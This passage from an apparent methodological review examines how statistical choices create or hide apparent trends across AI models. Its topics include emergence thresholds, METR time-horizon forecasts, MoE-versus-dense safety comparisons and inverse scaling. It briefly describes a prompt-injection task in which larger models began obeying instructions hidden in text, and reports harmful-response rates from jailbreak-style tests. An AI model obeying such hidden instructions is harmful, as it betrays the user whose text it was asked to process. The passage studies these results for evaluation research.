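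This result refutes the claim that all models below 22 billion parameters lack the ability. It doesn't rule out a threshold there for Anthropic's family, because the new study included no Anthropic models and scored the tests differently. Liu and colleagues then put the threshold at 3.8 billion, which repeats the original problem because they tested nothing between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the developer changes along with the size. GPT-2 and OLMo-1B are also base models, whereas Phi-3 had been trained to follow instructions and behave safely. Phi-3 outperformed all three Llama 2 models on BBQ despite being smaller. Liu and colleagues credit safety training as well as size, and acknowledge that no open family covered their whole range with one architecture and training procedure.

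Researchers also disagree about what these tests measure. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) examined models' behaviour and internal activations, and concluded that the models are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively while correcting themselves. If following an instruction about pronouns depends mainly on instruction training, any size threshold will move whenever that training improves.

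### Jumps created by the metric

A smooth improvement can look sudden if the score gives no credit for partial success. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument with a simple mathematical model. They assume that the loss (prediction error) per token falls as a power law with model size. The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−loss). If the score requires all ten tokens of a ten-token answer to be right, accuracy is roughly that probability to the tenth power.

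The next table applies their formula to a loss that halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters (billions) | Loss per token | One token correct | All ten correct | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% | 1.0 |

As models get larger, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then climbs. A small test makes the climb look more abrupt, because the smallest model would almost certainly score zero on 100 questions and a reader could conclude that it lacks the ability.

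Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models. Accuracy on longer answers appeared to jump with model size, while a score based on the number of wrong tokens improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model performed above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics. When they rescored one model family with a continuous metric, its apparent jumps disappeared.

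Four models are too few to establish that a trend is smooth. The GPT-3 models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap between the two largest. The published data can be explained without a jump, but there could still be one within that gap.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints (saved copies of models from different points in training) on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, a squared prediction error. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Because performance was plotted against loss rather than model size, this is evidence of a threshold in how well a model predicts text. Developers can reach that threshold with more data as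 well as more parameters. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during training.

The moral self-correction results don't all fit the metric explanation either. Winogender uses the probabilities a model assigns to pronouns, so it already gives partial credit. BBQ counts the answers a model chooses, and a small shift in probability can change that choice.

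### Jumps created by random seeds

Most scaling studies use one model of each size. Training involves chance, because a random seed determines the initial weights and often the order of the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size to see how much the seed matters. On a task that involved adding longer numbers than those in training, at many sizes some runs generalised well and others mostly failed, with few in between.

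As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose more gradually. On a counting task, performance jumped suddenly with size under one random seed and followed a nearly straight line under another, although the data and training settings were the same. Runs still split into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous error score, so an all-or-nothing metric did not cause the split.

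A study with one run per model size can find a sharp threshold even when the chance of learning a skill rises smoothly with size. If that chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% across five increasing sizes, the study has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump, with failure at every size below the jump and success at every size above it.

| Place of the jump | Probability |
|---|---|
| Between the first and second sizes | 9% |
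| Between the second and third | 20% |
| Between the third and fourth | 20% |
| Between the fourth and fifth | 9% |
| No single clean jump | 43% |

Two teams could therefore train the same five sizes in the same way and publish different thresholds, even though the underlying probability has none.

Zhao and colleagues did find a different kind of threshold that was real. No model with fewer than three layers or two attention heads (the components that let a transformer use information from earlier tokens) did well on addition. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a study with one run per size would usually have placed the threshold too high.

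Because training hundreds of large language models is too expensive, the team instead randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen 2.5 models 80 times, then trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies all scored around or above 25%. This shows that real language models can split in the same way, but the experiment covered only two sizes and randomised only the top of each network, so it doesn't estimate how often the splits occur in ordinary pretraining.

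In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided that substitution by using Pythia, an open family with ten fully trained seeds at each of several small sizes. They tested models from 14 million to 410 million parameters on a prompt that required repeating an earlier sequence. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, so even these sizes may not be past the threshold.

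Baherwani and colleagues also followed each model through training. The skill appeared abruptly, at a different time for each seed, and on average earlier in larger models. It appeared when several attention heads learned to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When they copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the change, most of the skill appeared there too. A small model that failed might have succeeded with more training steps, so a size threshold measured at the end of training depends partly on when the developer stopped.

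A model can therefore learn a skill suddenly within a training run even if the probability of learning it changes gradually with model size. This matters greatly for safety testing. If a dangerous skill has a 10% chance of appearing at a given size, finding nothing in one model is weak evidence about the next model trained with the same recipe, and only repeated runs would reveal the risk.

### Has AI progress accelerated?

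The best-documented comparison of curves plots capability against release date instead of size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The first is Epoch's own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The second is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The other two measures cover mathematics and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

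The eight candidates were a straight line, a broken line, five curves that accelerate in different ways, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Epoch AI ranked the candidates by how well they predicted later models, rather than by how well they fit past data. The researchers fitted each one to the early data, measured its error on models released over the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. Extra parameters do not automatically help in this test, because a curve that has adapted to noise will predict badly.

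Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, performed best, with progress roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models. This pair has four parameters, as a broken line does, but it divides the models by type, so the researchers did not have to search for a date. The "reasoning model" label still covers several changes made within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and the fit cannot separate their effects.

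WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

To test how stable the ranking was, Epoch AI removed observations one at a time, or in blocks, and checked whether a different curve ranked first. For each measure, several accelerating curves performed about as well as the best one. The group concluded that progress had accelerated but that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

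### Four curves for METR's time horizons

A 2026 reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how much that remaining uncertainty matters for forecasts. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions, estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It then models ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, because ability rises with the logarithm of task length.

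All four fitted the data about equally well, with similar scores for predicting results left out of the fit. Their forecasts differ by years.

| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
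| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | |

Each interval holds only if its curve is correct. Someone who does not know which curve to use should combine the intervals, which would give a range from mid-2028 to never. The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the initial assumption about that date.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author refitted the curves to all the data and still could not tell which fit best. With the older models included, the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well, which is consistent with Epoch's finding of two different trends.

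The reanalysis also claimed that METR overstates models' 80% horizons, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, by about a factor of ten. It attributed this to wide variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length. METR researchers answered that their fitted curve already reflects much of that variation. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's published ones. He suggested that the gap came from tasks whose length METR had estimated without timing a person. The reanalysis's author accepted that he had described METR's method incorrectly, but the disagreement over the 80% horizons remained.

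METR has found similar sensitivity to the choice of curve relating task length to success. In a March 2026 note, METR fitted a range of reasonable curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2. In one check, changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered the estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit failures on easy tasks. A simple curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks.

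The estimated growth rate is less sensitive than the horizons to uncertainty in how long people take on each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that some variations moved the horizons by more than a factor of two, but none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length could, for example if METR recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but the available data could not test this.

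METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Its first sign of a faster trend came from only six 2024 models, but later models supported it. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is also almost exactly tenfold per year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived.

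On an accelerating curve, the doubling time would have kept shrinking during 2026. The two figures match, so they show no sign of this, but METR had introduced new and harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is a weak test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR did find further acceleration in another analysis, where it estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The whole interval is above 1, so this evidence favours acceleration, but the two ends of the interval imply very different forecasts.

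## Architecture comparisons with one or two models on each side

Many safety studies compare mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with dense models. Others compare reasoning models with models that answer directly. These comparisons often have one to three models on each side. The models usually also differ in developer, release date, training data and post-training, and any of these differences could explain a gap in their safety scores.

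### When architecture and family coincide

Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, compared three dense models with an MoE model from the same developer. They gave every model 300 malicious prompts and measured how often it gave a harmful response.

| Developer | Dense model | Harmful (%) | MoE model | Harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-4B | 10.8 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 |
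| Mistral | Mistral-7B | 75.8 | Mixtral-8x7B | 34.6 |
| Microsoft | Phi3-4B | 18.4 | Phi-3.5-MoE | 9.7 |

The MoE model did better in all three pairs. But each MoE model has at least seven times as many total parameters as its dense partner, and according to a footnote, the comparison "was not controlled". Another table in the paper includes Qwen3-32B, a dense model close to the MoE model in total size. With extended reasoning switched off, as in the first comparison, Qwen3-32B had a harmful rate of 7.6%, and the gap between it and the MoE model shrinks to less than one prompt in 300. With reasoning switched on, the MoE model was 9 points better than Qwen3-32B but only 1.6 points better than the dense Qwen3-8B. The apparent advantage of MoE therefore depends on which dense model is used for comparison.

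Even a large model family offers few pairs of dense and MoE models to compare. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists six dense models and two MoE models. The pair closest in size, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also differs in depth (64 layers against 48). The larger MoE model has 235 billion parameters, and no dense model in the family is near that size.

The problem is worse when all the dense models come from developer A and all the MoE models from developer B. The expected gap between the two groups is then

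a + u_B − u_A,

where a is the effect of architecture and u is, as before, a family's shift in level. Testing more models from A and B does not shrink u_B − u_A. If family levels vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, two families will differ with a standard deviation of about 11 points even when architecture has no effect. A regression can't separate the two, because the variable for family and the variable for architecture are identical.

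Post-training alone can produce gaps of this kind. *aiXamine* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with derivatives that had the same architecture but different post-training. The original models and their derivatives often differed more in safety and usefulness than models from different developers did.

### The smallest p-value an exact test can give

The permutation test described earlier can also compare two groups of models. The researcher shuffles the labels "dense" and "MoE" and recalculates the gap between the group averages each time. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* explains that such a test is exact when it covers every rearrangement, so the p-value does not depend on assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

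There are 20 ways to label three of six models as MoE and the other three as dense. If every MoE model scores below every dense model, only the actual labeling and its reverse give a difference that extreme, so the two-sided permutation p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

| Models on each side | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
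| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

A comparison of three models against three cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if the groups are 90 points apart. Four against four can barely reach it. *LigHTS*, a biology paper with four gels per group, notes that correcting for two comparisons can push the minimum p-value back above 0.05. The same applies to a safety study that tests four models per side on two benchmarks. An ordinary t-test can give a smaller p-value, but three or four models are too few to check its assumption that scores are normally distributed.

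A p-value of 0.10 is the strongest possible result when comparing three models against three, but a weak one when comparing ten against ten. *Dynamic Tracking of Native Precursors in Adult Mice*, which had similarly small groups, marks the non-significant p-values that were as low as the design allowed. Architecture comparisons could easily mark theirs the same way.

Yan and colleagues also trained three dense and three MoE models further on school mathematics problems. Harmful responses rose by an average of 8.6 points in the dense models and 5.4 in the MoE models. The exact test gives p = 0.60 for that difference, mainly because the largest rise, 14.2 points, was in Mixtral, an MoE model.

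When each family supplies a dense model and an MoE model, a sign test is more suitable. If architecture made no difference, the MoE model would be safer in about half of the families, as with coin tosses. The probability that the same architecture is safer in all k families would then be 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 0.25 for three families, 0.125 for four, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. The three pairs in the first table agree perfectly and still give only p = 0.25. With one exception, it takes nine families to bring p below 0.05, since eight out of nine give p = 0.04 but seven out of eight give 0.07.

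The sign test ignores how large each difference is. *On the implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (2021) is a guide to a method that also uses the size. The method makes a separate estimate in each group, then flips the signs of those estimates in every combination. It does not need the groups to be alike and can work with as few as five. But if the groups are five model families, there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is again 0.0625.

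### A "MoE safety penalty" from one pair

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing the safety of models where no labelled benchmark exists. One language model plays a user and probes the model under test for five turns, and another grades the severity of any failure. The tool converts the grades to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. In an appendix, the researchers report a "MoE safety penalty" of about 12 points from comparing a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with a dense model, Qwen3.5-27B. The 12-point figure comes from one of seven sets of test scenarios.

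| Scenarios | Dense 4B | Dense 27B | MoE 35B | MoE minus dense 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, safety | 69 | 90 | 78 | −12 |
| Norwegian, language | 15 | 48 | 37 | −11 |
| English, system prompt | 77 | 91 | 84 | −7 |
| Norwegian, public sector | 26 | 53 | 51 | −2 |
| Norwegian, safety | 24 | 69 | 68 | −1 |
| English, health | 58 | 69 | 70 | +1 |
| Norwegian, healthcare | 28 | 70 | 72 | +2 |

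Each score is an average of ten runs. The 12-point gap is about 2.8 times its standard error from rerunning the test, so these two models probably differ on the English safety scenarios, although this is the largest of seven gaps. The gap almost disappears on the Norwegian safety scenarios and averages about 4 points over all seven sets.

One pair cannot show that the MoE design caused the gap, because two models from one family also differ for reasons unrelated to architecture. In the earlier example, models vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and families account for 60% of the variance. The difference between two models from the same family would then have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a gap of 12 would not be unusual.

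Gautam and colleagues suggest that the number of active parameters matters more for safety than the total. If so, the MoE model, which activates about 3.5 billion parameters per token, should score about the same as the dense 4-billion-parameter model. But it scores 7 to 44 points higher on every set, and on most of the Norwegian sets it is very close to the dense 27B model. The results in their table therefore give the explanation little support.

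The researchers call the patterns descriptive findings, not rankings, and say that a different judge or set of scenarios would shift the scores. The only judge in this experiment was a compressed version of the MoE model itself. Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own answers, which would make the reported penalty too small, but the experiment offers no way to check this. Readers who see the phrase "MoE safety penalty" without the appendix will probably still take it to mean a property of the architecture.

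In a different test of the same two models, *PsychoSafe* (2026) found almost no gap. The MoE model complied with 26.9% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and the dense model complied with 25.4%. With another system prompt, the MoE model complied slightly less often than the dense one. The MoE model was clearly weaker only on requests written in a simple cipher, where it complied with 12.9% and the dense model with 4.7%.

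Wider comparisons don't agree on a direction either. *MoE-RBench* (2024) found that MoE models responded to harmful instructions about as safely as dense models of similar size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that the safest flagship models use MoE but that the effect of the design "remains unclear". *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared MoE and dense Qwen3.5 models on emotional support, and the MoE models initially won nearly all of 27 comparisons. The researchers then removed conversations in which a model had leaked its hidden reasoning, which left 18 comparisons. The MoE model won all nine in one pair, and the dense model won four and tied five in the other.

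### Running the same model both ways

Comparing two models from the same family cancels the family's effect on their scores. Running one model in two modes also cancels the effect of that model's own peculiarities, because both scores come from the same weights. This design is easy to use because many recent models let the user switch extended reasoning on or off. Yan and colleagues tried it on four Qwen3 models and found that switching reasoning on raised the harmful rate in all four, by 6 to 15.5 points. This is much better evidence about reasoning than their three architecture pairs are about MoE, but all four models belong to one family, so it is weak evidence about how the switch would affect another developer's models.

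*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger example, though it studies mathematics rather than safety. It tested open models on 30,000 school-level word problems in 15 languages and ran 11 of the models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.5 | 46.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.4 | 75.4 | 18.0 |
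| Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 87.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1 | 89.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.4 | 91.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.9 | 93.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78.0 | 89.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.1 | 91.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.7 | 94.9 | 1.2 |
| Granite 3.2 2B | 23.8 | 25.9 | 2.1 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 44.3 | 55.3 | 11.0 |

All 11 models improved with reasoning on, but they come from only three families, two of them successive generations of Qwen. A sign test on three families that agree gives p = 0.25, compared with p = 0.001 for 11 independent models. On the English questions alone, both Granite models scored slightly lower with reasoning on. The researchers left out a twelfth model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose accuracy fell from 10.7% to 0.3% because its answers were almost empty with reasoning on. Excluding it is sensible in a study of mathematical ability, but the result is relevant to anyone choosing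 a setting for that model.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also checked whether some of their results arose only because strong models already scored too high to improve much. They repeated the analysis using only models that scored below 90% in English. The remaining models still ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so this was a fair check on the effect of size. But reasoning raises scores, so the cutoff removed reasoning runs more often than ordinary ones. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, stayed in with reasoning off (83.1%) but dropped out with reasoning on (90.3%), leaving its pair incomplete. Only three of the 11 pairs remained, those for Qwen3-0.6B and the two Granite models. The researchers declined to interpret the effects of reasoning in this subset and called the result "an absence of evidence rather than evidence of absence". Any study that filters models by score should count the complete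 pairs that remain.

The switch shows only what happens when a model that can already reason does so, not how training a model to reason changes it. The same study includes two separately trained versions of Olmo 3 7B. The reasoning version scored 73.5% and the ordinary one 51.9%, but that 22-point gap reflects the combined effect of every difference in their post-training.

### "This can happen" and "this happens in general"

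When no switch exists, researchers can still test two sibling models on the same items. If each item's result has variance σ² and the two models' results correlate at r, the difference between their mean scores on N shared items has variance 2σ²(1 − r)/N. Bugaud found a within-family correlation of 0.67 for questions about images, which would make the standard error 43% smaller than with separate sets of items.

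*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how comparing models on different items can mislead. The study asked eight open models to extract the structure of a prompt several times and measured how well the repeated answers matched, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The two MiniMax models averaged 0.96 and 0.70, but they had completed only two prompts in common, and both scored 1 on each. The gap came from prompts that only one of them had completed.

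Sarkar therefore compared siblings only on prompts that both had completed.

| Siblings compared | Shared prompts | Difference in reproducibility | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B minus 20B | 18 | −0.38 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) minus Ministral 3 (8B) | 18 | +0.06 | 0.37 |
| MiniMax M2.7 and M2.1 | 2 | 0 | No information |

Sarkar concludes from these results that a larger model in a family can be much less reproducible, but rejects the claim that larger models are less reproducible in general. The p-values are calculated across prompts, so they apply only to the named models. For GPT-OSS, 18 prompts are enough to show a clear decline. The evidence about families in general comes from only two families, one with a decline and one with a null result. If those two were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of families with such a decline would run from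 1% to 99%.

That interval narrows slowly as families are added, even if they all agree. When all n families show an effect, the lower end of the interval is 0.025^(1/n), which is 29% for three families and 54% for six. Finding the effect in six out of six families therefore supports the claim that most families show it, but not a much stronger claim.

An existence claim can still matter a great deal for safety. One well-measured case is enough to refute the assumption that a larger sibling is always at least as reliable, which gives a developer who relies on that assumption a reason to test each new size. The GPT-OSS case does not identify the cause, since the 120B and 20B models may differ in training as well as size. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in two pairs of Qwen models, the largest internal activation was 23 and 14 times lower in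 the MoE model than in its dense sibling. Despite these large differences, the paper calls the comparison observational because it covers only two pairs and the models in them may have been trained differently.

### Training each architecture on the same data

The direct way to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe is to train the models oneself. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six copies each of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, using a different random seed for each copy of an architecture. All three architectures used the same tokenizer and, for a given seed, were trained on the same text in the same order.

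The researchers then recorded the probability each model gave to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the logarithms of these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, both between copies of one architecture and between different architectures. All the models first relied on how common a word is, then increasingly on which words usually follow the preceding few.

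The copies trained from different seeds show how much models vary by chance alone, which a comparison of released models cannot do. With six copies of each architecture, there are also 924 ways to split the twelve models into two groups of six, so an exact test could give a p-value as low as 0.002. Because the researchers chose the architectures and held the data fixed, they could attribute a difference between the groups to the architecture under this training recipe, though another recipe might suit one of the designs better.

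The finding does not settle any question about safety. A high correlation is compatible with a constant difference between architectures, because adding the same amount to every value does not change the correlation. The models had only 130 to 169 million parameters, saw about 2 billion tokens and had no post-training, so they had not learned to refuse requests. None of them used MoE. A comparable test of the "MoE safety penalty" would have to put several dense and MoE models through identical pretraining and post-training, which is far more expensive than comparing two downloaded Qwen models.

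## Published trends that later failed to hold

Between 2021 and 2023, several studies concluded that larger language models were less truthful, more sycophantic, worse at certain trick questions or less faithful in their written reasoning. Later evidence reversed or weakened each conclusion. The models are several generations old and their scores matter little today, but researchers have had time to test these trends on other model families and larger models. Few recent cross-model studies have had such follow-up.

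### Inverse scaling and its reversal

Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models get larger. In 2022, the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks that showed it. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won third prizes. No task won a larger prize, mainly because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

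Most of the winning tasks contain a trap that people easily avoid. In Redefine, the model must treat π as 462 and give its first digit. In Memo Trap, it must write a famous quotation with a different last word. In Hindsight Neglect, it must judge whether a bet was sensible, after examples in which every sensible bet won and every foolish one lost. In the final question, a sensible bet loses or a foolish one wins.

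Contestants developed their tasks on GPT-3. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of one family. On most of the winning tasks, performance fell with scale in most of the model series. Few cross-model studies make such a check. However, the extra models did not extend the range of scale very far, since none had more than 280 billion parameters or used more than 563 zettaFLOPs of training compute (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ calculations).

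In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM. The largest was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where the score is a loss and lower is better.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
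| Negation QA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
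| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, with performance falling as models grew. Performance on one task improved with each increase in model size, and performance on the other six was U-shaped, falling and then recovering. Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks resemble an easier one. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one and get the answer wrong, and large models do the real one. The researchers call this explanation speculative.

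The reversal is based on four models from one family, and every U-shape depends on a single model at one end of the size range. Without the 540-billion-parameter model, performance on Negation QA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs never recovers. Performance on Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction only improves with size if the 1-billion-parameter model is left out. That smallest model is also a poor comparison because it was trained on 40 billion tokens, while the other three were trained on 780 billion.

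The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 100%. The drop from 100% to 0% between the two smallest models may therefore reflect a change in their default answer rather than in their logical ability. Average accuracy falls by 16 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and this task accounts for 10 of them.

On nine of the 11 tasks, the worst result came from one or both of the middle-sized models, which have 8 and 62 billion parameters. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because all the tasks share the same four models. If something other than size weakened the two middle models, it could have lowered their scores on many tasks together.

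The labels also involve judgement. The paper counts Prompt Injection as inverse, although its loss rises and then partly falls again, as in the U-shaped tasks. With four models, one wrong number can also change the shape of a curve. An early version of the paper reported one U-shape too few because its first author had swapped two scores of the 62-billion-parameter model.

The trends also depend on the prompt. When the researchers added one worked example to each question, the trends on all four remaining inverse tasks became flat or U-shaped. The largest model's score on Redefine rose from 44.1% to 69.1%. On Pattern Matching Suppression, the choice of example also affected the score. The 540-billion-parameter model scored 24.4% when each question came with a randomly chosen example and 0.2% when every question used the same one.

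McKenzie and colleagues replied that three of the six U-shaped tasks (Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Negation QA) still ended below the scores of small PaLM models. The figures in the table show the same for Modus Tollens. Only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect ended above the smallest model's score, so a U-shaped trend does not mean that the largest model solved the task.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not recover on the same tasks as PaLM. GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM's performance had kept falling with scale, and scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, where PaLM's performance had begun to rise again. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models.

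Trends can also reverse for the worse, as in the Prompt Injection task, where the model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying an instruction hidden in it. Very small models could not do this at all. Performance improved until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, then declined as larger models began to follow the hidden instruction. A researcher who had tested only models below that level would have predicted steady improvement.

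The original finding still holds for the contest's models, and on Redefine the largest model did worse than the smallest in every series, including PaLM. It failed as a prediction about larger models, mostly because the contest's models covered too narrow a range of sizes. Selection probably contributed, because the organisers picked 11 of 99 submissions partly for how strongly performance fell, and results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme in new models.

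### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested GPT-3, GPT-2, GPT-Neo/J and a T5-based model. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, and people on 94%. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the training objective, because a model that learns to imitate web text also learns popular falsehoods, and a larger model imitates better.

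The trend appeared in several model families, which makes it stronger than a single-family result. But the researchers had used the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, to help filter the questions and answers, and they expected this to lower its score relative to models of similar size. The filtering may therefore have produced part of the decline.

Results available by early 2022 showed scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rising slightly with size in three newer model families, although each trend came from only three models. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback, scored 28.5% at 175 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo had scored about 26% with 0.125 billion. If the InstructGPT trend continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%. Among Anthropic's smaller models, scores still fell with size, which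 fits the U-shape that Wei and colleagues noted for TruthfulQA in another collection of tests.

The researchers' suggestion that fine-tuning would improve truthfulness more than scaling up held up better than the trend. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model scored about 31% after RLHF, while DeepMind's Gopher, with five times as many parameters, scored 27.3%. The decline with size was therefore at most a property of models trained only to imitate text, and developers now release few assistants without further training.

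Researchers have since found that the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA partly measure the wording of the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a new version.

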